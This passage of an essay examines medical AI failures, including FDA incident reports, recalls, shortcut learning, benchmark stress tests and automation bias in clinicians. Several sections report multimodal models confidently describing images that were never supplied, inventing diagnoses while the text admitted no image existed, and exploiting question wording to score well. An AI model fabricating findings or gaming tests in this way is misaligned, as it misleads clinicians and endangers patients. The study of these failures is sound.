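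Problems with use caused only 18 events (7%), but 10 of the 18 harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems. Use problems were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). This ratio applies only to reported events. Manufacturers may have to report faults that hurt nobody, whereas users may never mention their own harmless slips. That difference alone would make use problems look more dangerous than they are.

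Five of the use problems concerned a home heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm while its owner was having a heart attack. One man with a completely blocked artery put off seeking help because of the result. The monitor detects irregular rhythms, and a heart attack can leave the rhythm normal, so its reading may well have been correct. A cardiologist would know that a normal rhythm doesn't rule out a heart attack. The manufacturer's instructions said that the device couldn't detect heart attacks, but a warning beside each result might have been more useful to someone with chest pain.

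Many reports lack the detail needed for this kind of judgement. Babic and colleagues collected 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. None recorded where the event happened, and nearly a third gave no date. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, supplied 63% of the reports. (The paper also says that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, but this cannot be right, because the four product categories with the most reports make up only 82%.)

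The labels can also be misleading. MAUDE classified two of the 943 events as deaths, both involving users of the glucose meter, but neither report contained any sign that the meter was at fault. In another report, HeartFlow's software missed a serious narrowing of a patient's arteries, and the company's investigation traced the error to a human analyst. The Australian researchers classified a similar false negative as an algorithm error but acknowledge that they could not check causes independently.

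Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices that the FDA lists as using AI. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming. One report alleges that Sonio Detect, an aid for prenatal ultrasound, attached the wrong names to parts of the fetus. If true, this would be a clear failure of understanding, since a trained sonographer would recognise the anatomy. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio Detect, says the report does not indicate a safety issue.

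According to another 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed or to confused users, but would not fully explain each case.

### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. In the three years or so before the change, the FDA received eight reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. In the four years or so after it, the agency received at least 100, according to Reuters. At least 10 people were injured, according to the reports. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two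 patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, and one argues that the product was safer before the company added AI.

That is roughly a ninefold rise in reports per year. To see what it implies about safety, it helps to divide the number of reports into its parts:

$$\text{reports}=\text{operations}\times\text{problems per operation}\times\text{reports per problem}$$

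If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021, and each problem led to three times as many reports, the total would rise ninefold with no change in safety. The FDA's data do not include the number of operations. The injuries and lawsuits may also have led to more reporting, and several reports can describe the same operation.

Even if the system became more dangerous, the AI may not be the reason. Acclarent says that its machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments, which is a different problem. Misidentified anatomy could mislead a surgeon in a similar way, but the reports don't establish that this happened. The two stroke cases also involved the same surgeon, so they are not independent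 evidence about the product.

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replies that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system or its AI and any injury. The first point is accurate, but the reports do not rule out a causal link either. The claim that AI caused these injuries is so far unproven. To test it, investigators would need to know how many operations surgeons performed before and after the change, which features they had switched on, and whether reports on similar systems without AI rose over the same years.

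### Recalls

A recall is better evidence of a fault than an incident report, because the manufacturer or the FDA has decided that the product needs action. That action may be a correction, such as a software update, rather than removal from the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 search of the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices. The search found 182 recall events affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). A single recall covering three devices counts as three events. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. This comparison measures how early recalls came, not how likely devices were to be recalled. The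 health department, which oversees the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, report a lower figure of 43 recalled devices out of 903 (4.8%). Part of the gap comes from timing. Ren and colleagues took their recall data from an existing data set and stopped at the end of August 2024, while Lee and colleagues used a slightly longer list and searched about three months later.

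Timing probably doesn't explain all of it. Another American team, which also searched in November 2024, found 40 recalled devices among the 691 on an older version of the FDA's list. If that count and Lee's were both right, nearly 8% of the devices added since July 2023 (about 20 of 259) would already have had recalls. But Lee and colleagues estimate that only 3.4% of devices have a recall in their first year. The teams therefore probably matched recalls to devices differently. Matching may require judgement when a recall covers a whole scanner and the AI is one component.

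Both studies link recalls to weak clinical evidence, but Ren and colleagues' adjusted result is less certain. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In Ren and colleagues' data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After they adjusted for other characteristics, devices with no information about such a study had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with one. The 95% credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true value if the model is right, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could be slightly lower or more than three times as high.

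For one type of device that has a usage problem described in European safety notices but no clinical study, the model estimates a 49% chance of recall within a year, with an interval from 10% to 98%. This much uncertainty is unavoidable with 43 recalled devices and more than 30 possible explanatory factors.

Ren and colleagues also write that problems with use most often triggered recalls. Of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 12 had a recall, compared with 31 of the other 872. The association is strong, but the analysis doesn't show that the usage problems led to the recalls, or even that they came first.

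A large share of the recalls seem to have had little to do with a model's understanding of medicine. Products that combine software with hardware made up 29 of the 43 recalled devices, but only about a quarter of all devices in the study. The team that examined 691 devices attributed 85 of 113 recalls to software issues, but its examples include images that appeared back to front and a program that could open another patient's scan for comparison. Faults like these can cause a wrong diagnosis, and fixing them means correcting the program.

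### The share that understanding would have prevented

The Australian researchers classified 266 events, of which 25 (9%) were algorithm errors. A generous estimate of the events that better understanding in the model could have prevented includes these 25 and the 15 with faulty data, since a model that recognised a spoiled image could have withheld its result. It also includes the 11 in which a user operated the device wrongly, since a competent colleague might have questioned a radiotherapy target that had moved off the tumour. The total is 51 events, or 19%. Some of the 25 algorithm errors may have been programming faults or human mistakes, so a reasonable rough estimate is that better understanding could have prevented a tenth of the recorded failures, with a fifth as the upper limit.

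These percentages depend heavily on one product. Without the mammography machine, the total would fall to 82 events, the 9% would rise to as much as 30%, and the 19% would rise to as much as 62%.

Unreported errors could change the result even more. Suppose a cancer-detection aid checks 100,000 scans a year, of which 5,000 show cancer. Its maker promised a sensitivity of 90%, but the model relies on a shortcut and achieves only 80% in ordinary use, so it misses 500 more cancers than expected. If those 500 misses were reported and added to the 266, the share of algorithm errors would rise from 9% to 69%. MAUDE data cannot show how many such aids are in use, if any.

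Audits suggest that many errors could be going unreported. The first version of Epic's sepsis model failed to flag 1,709 septic patients at Michigan. Any model would have missed some of them, but that total is more than six times the number of events that the Australian researchers found in nearly seven years of national reports.

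## Whether more capable models avoid these failures

Most of the medical aids that failed were small models trained for one task. Today's large models also learn from textbooks and research papers, so they can explain why a chest drain is not a sign of disease, or why asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Replacing a narrow model with a more knowledgeable one might help, because a mathematical result shows that an aid that copes with enough kinds of change must have causal knowledge. But a model can have knowledge without using it. In tests, large models have made impressive diagnoses and also confidently described scans that nobody supplied.

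### A theorem about robust decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what a decision-maker has to know in order to keep deciding well when its surroundings change. They treat the surroundings as variables linked by cause and effect, such as infection and pulse. A change is an intervention that sets or shifts a variable by a fixed rule, as a drug that slows everyone's pulse does. They measure the quality of decisions by regret, the expected benefit lost compared with the best possible decisions:

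$$\delta=E[U\mid\text{best decisions}]-E[U\mid\text{actual decisions}]$$

They proved that if regret is zero under every such change and every mixture of changes, one can work out a complete causal model of whatever influences the outcome from the decisions alone. If regret is small, the model is approximate, and the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out good decisions for each change.

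An aid's decisions can reveal what it knows. Suppose an ideal aid recommends testing everyone on a ward for an infection if more than 10% have it. Staff tell the aid that a random share *q* of the patients has taken a drug that always cures the infection. If 30% had it before, (1−*q*) × 30% have it now, so the aid should stop recommending tests once *q* passes two thirds. An observer who sees it stop there can calculate the original 30%. Now suppose staff say instead that every patient has taken beta blockers. The ideal aid's recommendation stays the same, because slowing the pulse doesn't cure an infection. If a fast pulse caused infections, the aid would have to take the beta blockers into account. The general proof combines many such changes to reconstruct every causal link.

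Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so judging their risk requires knowing how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that matched this ability would need similar knowledge, however its builders had trained it.

### What the theorem leaves open

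The proof assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome. Labelling a scan fits this assumption, but a sepsis alert that leads to treatment does not. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to decisions that affect the outcome.

A more important condition is that the aid must do well under changes to *all* the variables. A narrow classifier doesn't have to meet this condition. A melanoma aid, for example, has to cope with ink and new cameras, but not with every imaginable change in the biology of skin. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes requires only part of the causal model, and a classifier used with one camera in one clinic may need very little of it.

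The theorem also takes the measure of benefit as given, so an aid could have a perfect causal model of American medical spending and still direct nurses to the wrong patients. The theorem doesn't naturally cover changes in how people selected the cases, which is the problem with fraud records, or the arrival of a new variable, such as a virus.

Even where the theorem applies, ordinary training may not supply the causal knowledge. The formula for adjusting a score to a new prevalence assumes that the disease produces the findings, as a tumour produces a shadow on a scan. Smoking, by contrast, helps cause lung cancer. A clinic with more smokers will see more cancer, but each smoker's risk may be the same as before, and the formula would wrongly raise it. An archive of findings and diagnoses can fit either causal direction equally well, so a model generally can't learn from it alone which correction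 to use. A model that had also learned some medicine from textbooks might be able to choose correctly.

### Ranking diseases by cause

Causal knowledge can change a diagnosis even when nothing about the hospital has changed. In 2020, Jonathan Richens and two colleagues proposed that diagnostic software should rank diseases by how well they explain a patient's symptoms, not only by how likely the patient is to have each disease.

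Suppose that 600 of 1,000 long-term smokers have emphysema, which damages the lungs, and 50 have angina, in which the heart gets too little blood. Angina gives 40 of the 50 a tight chest pain when they climb stairs. Another 60 smokers, none of whom have angina, have the same pain from various other causes, each accounting for no more than 20 of them. Assume that emphysema doesn't cause this pain and is as common among the 100 people with the pain as among the rest.

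| Disease | Share of people with the pain who have the disease | Share whose pain would stop if doctors cured the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 60% | 0% |
| Angina | 40% | 40% |

Software that ranks diseases by correlation puts emphysema first, while software that ranks them by cause puts angina first. A doctor trying to explain the pain should check the heart. The patient still has emphysema, which may need treatment, so the better ranking depends on the question. A classifier used only to detect whether a mole is a melanoma doesn't need a causal ranking.

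The builders can't fill in that column from patient records alone, because the records never show how the same person would have felt without the disease. That information has to come from medical knowledge or experiments.

### Is tested reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not demand this kind of understanding from its software. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and no one is yet certain why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors were right to prescribe these drugs because experience and trials showed that they helped. On this view, a hospital should judge an aid by how accurately it does its task, whether or not it understands the task.

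Reasoning from a plausible mechanism can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Doctors used to give some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. A large trial then found that the drugs increased the death rate.

The usual reply is that a test shows an aid to be reliable only under conditions like those tested. Google's mammography system, for example, did well on past images but then recalled far too many women in London. The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks, because an aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital and human bodies change slowly, whereas a software update can change an aid's inputs overnight.

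The disagreement seems to be about how many untested conditions an aid will meet and how quickly somebody will notice a problem. The London team could raise the thresholds without the system needing to understand why its scores had risen, but that approach fails when nobody notices the errors.

Relying on tested reliability also fails if nobody does the tests. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images. Only 173 (24.5%) had confirmed independent external validation, and only 10 (1.4%) reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

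### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain and scan. Several groups have used large collections of these images to train foundation models, which are large models meant for reuse in many tasks. Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation, and developers can train a small classifier on these representations to detect a particular cancer. One might expect training on images from many hospitals to make a model less sensitive to any one laboratory's stain.

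*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models and found that their representations predicted the hospital more accurately than the tissue or the type of cancer. The hospital information also affected classification, since the researchers traced the classifiers' errors to images of other classes from the same hospital.

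*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a benchmark that extends this work to 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its robustness index is high if the images closest together in a model's representation tend to show the same kind of tissue, and low if they tend to come from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study by Kömen and colleagues in which 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust.

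In that study, models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69. This is some of the most direct evidence that scale reduces reliance on a shortcut, though the models also differed in other ways. Scale did not remove the problem, however, and performance still dropped between hospitals even after the researchers standardised the stain colours and corrected the representations.

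Training models specifically to avoid the shortcut has helped more. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training to reduce the influence of stain and scanner differences raised every tested model's index by 0.048 to 0.366, to roughly 0.9. The models' ability to group images by biological class changed comparatively little. These are improvements in the models' representations, and the index doesn't measure how many cancers a model misses.

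A newer design does not guarantee better use of the image either. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision transformer, the design behind many foundation models, with an older convolutional network at classifying breast ultrasound images. The transformer could classify an image correctly while giving the most weight to areas outside the lump, whereas the convolutional network tended to focus on the lump. Pretraining on pairs of images and text moved the transformer's focus towards the lump. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the diagnostic logic in medical language, but each image's text was a short prompt built from its label, so it is doubtful that the text added much medical knowledge.

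### Medical questions with the images removed

Large language models that also accept images can answer questions about X-rays, skin photographs and tissue slides. Many score highly on medical tests. These scores could come from reading the image, from the patient's history or from clues in how the test was written.

To separate these explanations, *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) with the images removed. It then repeated the test on 175 of the questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer from the text alone.

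| Model | NEJM questions, with image | Without image | 175 questions that need the image, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |

A good score without the image is not always a fault, since doctors can often diagnose from the history too. The 175 questions are a better test. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, and a model that knew 22% of the answers and guessed the rest would score nearly 38%, as these models did. They must have found clues that the clinicians missed, or remembered questions that were already on the internet. GPT-4o, an older model, usually refused to answer, as a competent doctor would if the image were missing. It therefore scored only 3.4%, which looks like failure on a leaderboard.

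Changing the answer options gave weaker evidence. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options in the questions without images, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. With the images present, its score rose by eight questions, which the researchers consider probably chance. The fall may also be chance, although every model they tested showed one. Replacing all the wrong options with irrelevant ones had a larger effect, lowering GPT-5's score without images to 20%, the level of random guessing. This suggests that the original wrong options had helped it find the right one.

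The researchers also replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%. Some of the new images may have been harder. A model that ignored the images and kept its old answers would have scored zero, so both models were using the images, but less reliably than their original scores suggested.

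### Newer models and missing images

When Topol (2026) announced the publication of these stress tests in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, companies had already released newer models. Several later studies show that these models still have the problem.

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked models about images without attaching any. On average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind testers often use, most did so 90–100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent images, its answers leaned heavily towards disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A failed upload could therefore lead to a false diagnosis of an urgent condition.

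On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy after the researchers removed the images. This somewhat overstates the problem, because models can get some answers right by luck. A model that scores 70% on five-option questions with the images would keep 29% of that accuracy by guessing at random without them.

That explanation fits another of their experiments less well. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which can't process images, on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions it beat the leading models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions presumably shared wording patterns with the training questions, much as held-out X-rays from one hospital have the same metal markers as the training X-rays. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that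 a model can read X-rays.

*Hearsay* (2026) repeated the missing-image test on GPT-5.4 and Claude. When the prompt mentioned a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94% of its answers. When the researchers changed the words to "skin lesion", it refused every time. GPT-5.4's invented diagnoses did not depend on a single word like this. For 66% of the invented diagnoses in one set of Claude's answers, Claude filled in the diagnosis field but acknowledged in the accompanying text that there was no image. A doctor reading the text would probably notice this, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would add the invented diagnosis to the patient's record.

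Targeted training can also help. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained a model to answer only when the image supports the question. In one example, the question was about tissue around the aorta on a CT scan. The original model described a scan when given a blank image, and treated a different medical image as the right one. The trained model declined both times and still answered when given the real scan. The study also counts how often models decline valid images, which matters because an aid that refuses too often creates the same burden as the Thai eye-screening system.

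Problems also occur without images. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, on the narrow question of how urgently a person needs care. The researchers used 60 cases written by clinicians and varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. That may well be true, but the announcement doesn't repeat the earlier test.

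### Microsoft's simulated diagnoses

The strongest evidence for large models comes from a different sort of test, one with no answer options to exploit. *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes a simulation in which a system receives a short summary of a patient, then asks questions or orders tests one step at a time until it commits to a diagnosis. A second program, the gatekeeper, has the full case report and releases only what the system asks for. If the report doesn't contain a result, the gatekeeper invents a realistic one, because a missing result might hint that the test was irrelevant. A third program scores the diagnosis against the correct one on a five-point scale, and a four or five counts as correct.

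Microsoft's own system for this task, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second chooses the tests, the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks the work. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), this arrangement raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. The models had the same knowledge with and without it, so the gain came from organising the reasoning differently.

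Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports the results that accompanied the paper in *Science*. On very hard cases from the NEJM, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), describes a patient from the study who had weak legs, frequent falls, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered several tests and gave a vague, multi-factor explanation. MAI-DxO identified the patient's past stomach surgery and low fruit intake as relevant, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy. Connecting those facts requires broad medical knowledge, and the case is a good example of ranking diseases by how well they explain the symptoms.

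These are large differences, but the cases were simulated. The gatekeeper works from the text of the case report, so the system receives scan results as words, usually based on an expert's reading. This means the simulation doesn't test whether the system would rely on a hospital's stain or a chest drain. The gatekeeper also always gives an answer, so the simulation doesn't test how the system handles missing results. In the Russian hospitals, the models' calibration worsened as more results were missing. Every published case also has a diagnosis to find, so the NEJM score doesn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who is well.

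EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, finds that leading models can match or beat clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but that most of the studies used simulated cases and written case narratives. Those studies therefore did not establish patient outcomes either.

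### Which failures broader knowledge reduces

Large models are now very good at considering many explanations for an unusual set of symptoms, but the narrow aids did not fail for lack of that skill. Epic's sepsis model did not overlook a rare disease, and neither did the pneumonia models that recognised the hospital. Microsoft's result is good evidence that large models have medical knowledge, but only indirect evidence that such knowledge would have prevented these failures.

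Pathology models trained on more data tend to rely less on hospital-specific shortcuts, and targeted training reduces this reliance further, but the evidence shows only a partial reduction. Greater capability has not solved the problem of missing or unsuitable images. A model may still describe an image when the upload is empty, an error that a simple check for a file would catch. Targeted training looks promising for this problem too.

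Nobody seems to have tested whether large models avoid label leakage the way Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's model. A large model might avoid it because it would have learned why doctors order antibiotics, but it could still score well by using the orders.

The same uncertainty applies when a hospital fine-tunes a large model on its own archive. The original model may have learned that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but training on records like those from the 1990s would reward it for predicting the opposite. The theorem does not establish whether the model would retain what it had learned, which depends on the training. In the review by Phuntsho and colleagues, no method of adapting large models was consistently better than the others.

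A large model trained to reproduce a badly chosen target or biased fraud labels would make the same mistakes as the smaller models. It might spot such flaws if asked to review the plan before training, but testing this fairly would require new examples. Critics have written so much about the American spending label and the British liver score that a model could recognise both flaws from memory.

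## How well human review catches the errors

A hospital that can't be sure of its model usually relies on a clinician to check the output. A model may base its score on a chest drain or an antibiotic order, but a doctor who knows what these mean can disregard the score. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes the hope that people and software will catch each other's errors, but warns that recent studies cast doubt on it. Lawmakers also rely on human review. California passed a law in 2024 requiring a licensed physician to review decisions about whether care is medically necessary (Baser, 2026, *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*).

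### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a woman of 80 has become confused, and a sepsis aid gives her a low score because nobody has ordered tests for her yet. To correct the error, a nurse needs time to examine her and information that the aid lacks, such as how clearly the woman was speaking yesterday. The nurse also needs the skill to recognise early sepsis and the confidence to disagree with the aid. Something also has to prompt the nurse to look, and a low score doesn't produce an alert.

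Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can cause two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the usual terms for them: errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag.

A second check also adds little if it fails on the same patients as the first, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues. The share of cases that get past both is

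$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{aid misses})\times P(\text{reader misses}\mid\text{aid misses}).$$

If an aid and a radiologist each miss 10% of cancers independently, only 1% get past both. But if the radiologist misses 60% of the cancers that the aid misses, 6% get past both. Their misses can overlap like this because some tumours are hard for both to detect, or because the radiologist is less suspicious when the aid flags nothing.

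Sometimes the reviewer also produces the aid's input. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the aid's output and 69.2% accurate afterwards. The aid's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator. An operator who chose a poor view presumably gave the aid the same poor view. Five patients are too few to estimate average accuracy.

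### When the advice is wrong

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

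| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages probably wouldn't carry over to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study measured responses to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use. The comparison also includes no unaided readings, so part of the gap between results with right and wrong advice may come from the help that correct suggestions gave.

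*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an AuntMinnie article, describes a 2026 experiment that did include unaided reading. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had 10 readers interpret 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial product. In the 14 cases where the product had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the product. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their gaze also settled on these images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. These changes are small compared with the 32-point drop in sensitivity, so the readers may often have looked at the tumour and dismissed it.

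In 14 cases where the product wrongly marked healthy tissue, by contrast, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The product scores each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. On one healthy woman's images, it marked three spots and scored them between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the 10 readers had wanted to recall her when reading alone, but only two did with the aid. Readers can judge a marked spot for themselves, but nothing draws their attention to a tumour the product missed. Chen's team therefore wants manufacturers to set thresholds that miss fewer cancers without adding many marks. Readers took 34 seconds over cases with at least four marks and 25 seconds over cases with none.

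The experiment cannot show whether the product would help overall, because the product had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set. If it missed 10 of every 100 cancers in ordinary use, then at the rates above, readers would overlook about three that they would have found without it. To do more good than harm, it would have to help them find more than three extra cancers among the other 90.

Experts may resist some kinds of wrong advice completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery wall. When the software marked aneurysms that weren't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, but the result makes sense because an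 expert can inspect a marked artery and see that it is normal.

People's errors can mislead a reviewer too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Telling staff to be wary of computers may therefore do little if people struggle to set aside any plausible answer they have already been given.

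### Why heat maps seldom expose a shortcut

One proposed remedy is to show clinicians why the model gave its answer, often with a saliency map, or heat map. Sarah Jabbour, whose group had earlier trained networks to rely on patients' age, tested this in a 2023 study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, according to The Hospitalist, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the model's ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

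Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without any aid. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also deliberately built biased models, including one that gave a high pneumonia rating to anyone aged 80 or older. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not restore accuracy, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as an elderly patient's low bone density.

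If these effects held in practice, an aid without heat maps that was accurate for most patients but biased for one group would do more harm than good once that group made up about a fifth of patients:

$$\frac{2.9}{2.9+11.3}\approx 0.20$$

Below that share, the aid would improve average accuracy, but patients in the affected group would be worse off than with no aid.

The clinicians knew enough medicine to diagnose most of these patients unaided, but using the heat map required a different kind of knowledge. To recognize a bright patch over the ribs as a warning, they had to know that thin bones indicate age, that a network can detect age from them, and that it might use age in place of signs of disease. Jabbour says that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

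Even a reader with that knowledge would miss some shortcuts. A drain for a collapsed lung can lie in the same space as the air it removes, so a heat map that highlights that area doesn't show whether the model detected the air or the drain. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* adds that a heat map's plausibility does not prove that it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

Heat maps were more useful to DeGrave's group, but those researchers were looking for shortcuts and could test their suspicions by editing the X-rays. A doctor with one patient's image and a few minutes can't do that.

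According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch. For example, if an aid outlines a hairline fracture, a doctor can confirm in seconds a crack that might have taken minutes to find. A doctor would just as easily recognise violet surgical ink under the brightest part of a heat map. But deciding whether a hazy lung shows pneumonia or heart failure takes the same judgement with a heat map as without one.

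Other studies provide little evidence that heat maps help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the further gain was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the experiment included only cases in which the advice was correct. It therefore shows that explanations can persuade people to accept good advice, but not whether they help people reject bad advice.

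### Alert fatigue

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring the aid. After enough false alarms, staff respond to fewer alerts or dismiss them without looking, a pattern called alert fatigue. If an aid flags 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on a random fifth of its alerts, it can influence the care of only 12% of septic patients.

Staff have reasons for ignoring alerts, and they are right to ignore some. Ostermayer and colleagues link alert fatigue to alerts about illnesses the doctor already knows about, and many of the alerts for septic patients in Houston came late. Muting repeated alerts reduces interruptions, but Wong and colleagues stress that it does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

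Evidence on how often staff ignore the Epic sepsis model is weaker than it looks. Mirugwe writes that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, citing Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compares six scores that predict whether a ward patient will soon die or need intensive care. The sepsis model is not one of them, and the main text gives no acknowledgement rate. The nearest number there is 12.9%, the share of hospital stays in which a different score, eCART, crossed its high-risk threshold. Nothing shows that Mirugwe took the 13% from that result, but for now the figure has no confirmed source.

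Edelson and colleagues show how much the choice of score affects the workload. They set the scores to similar sensitivity for individual readings and counted the hospital stays with at least one alert.

| Score | Stays with an alert, out of 362,926 | Share of deteriorating patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| eCART, machine learning | 73,761 | 84% |
| NEWS, a simple points score | 115,301 | 84% |
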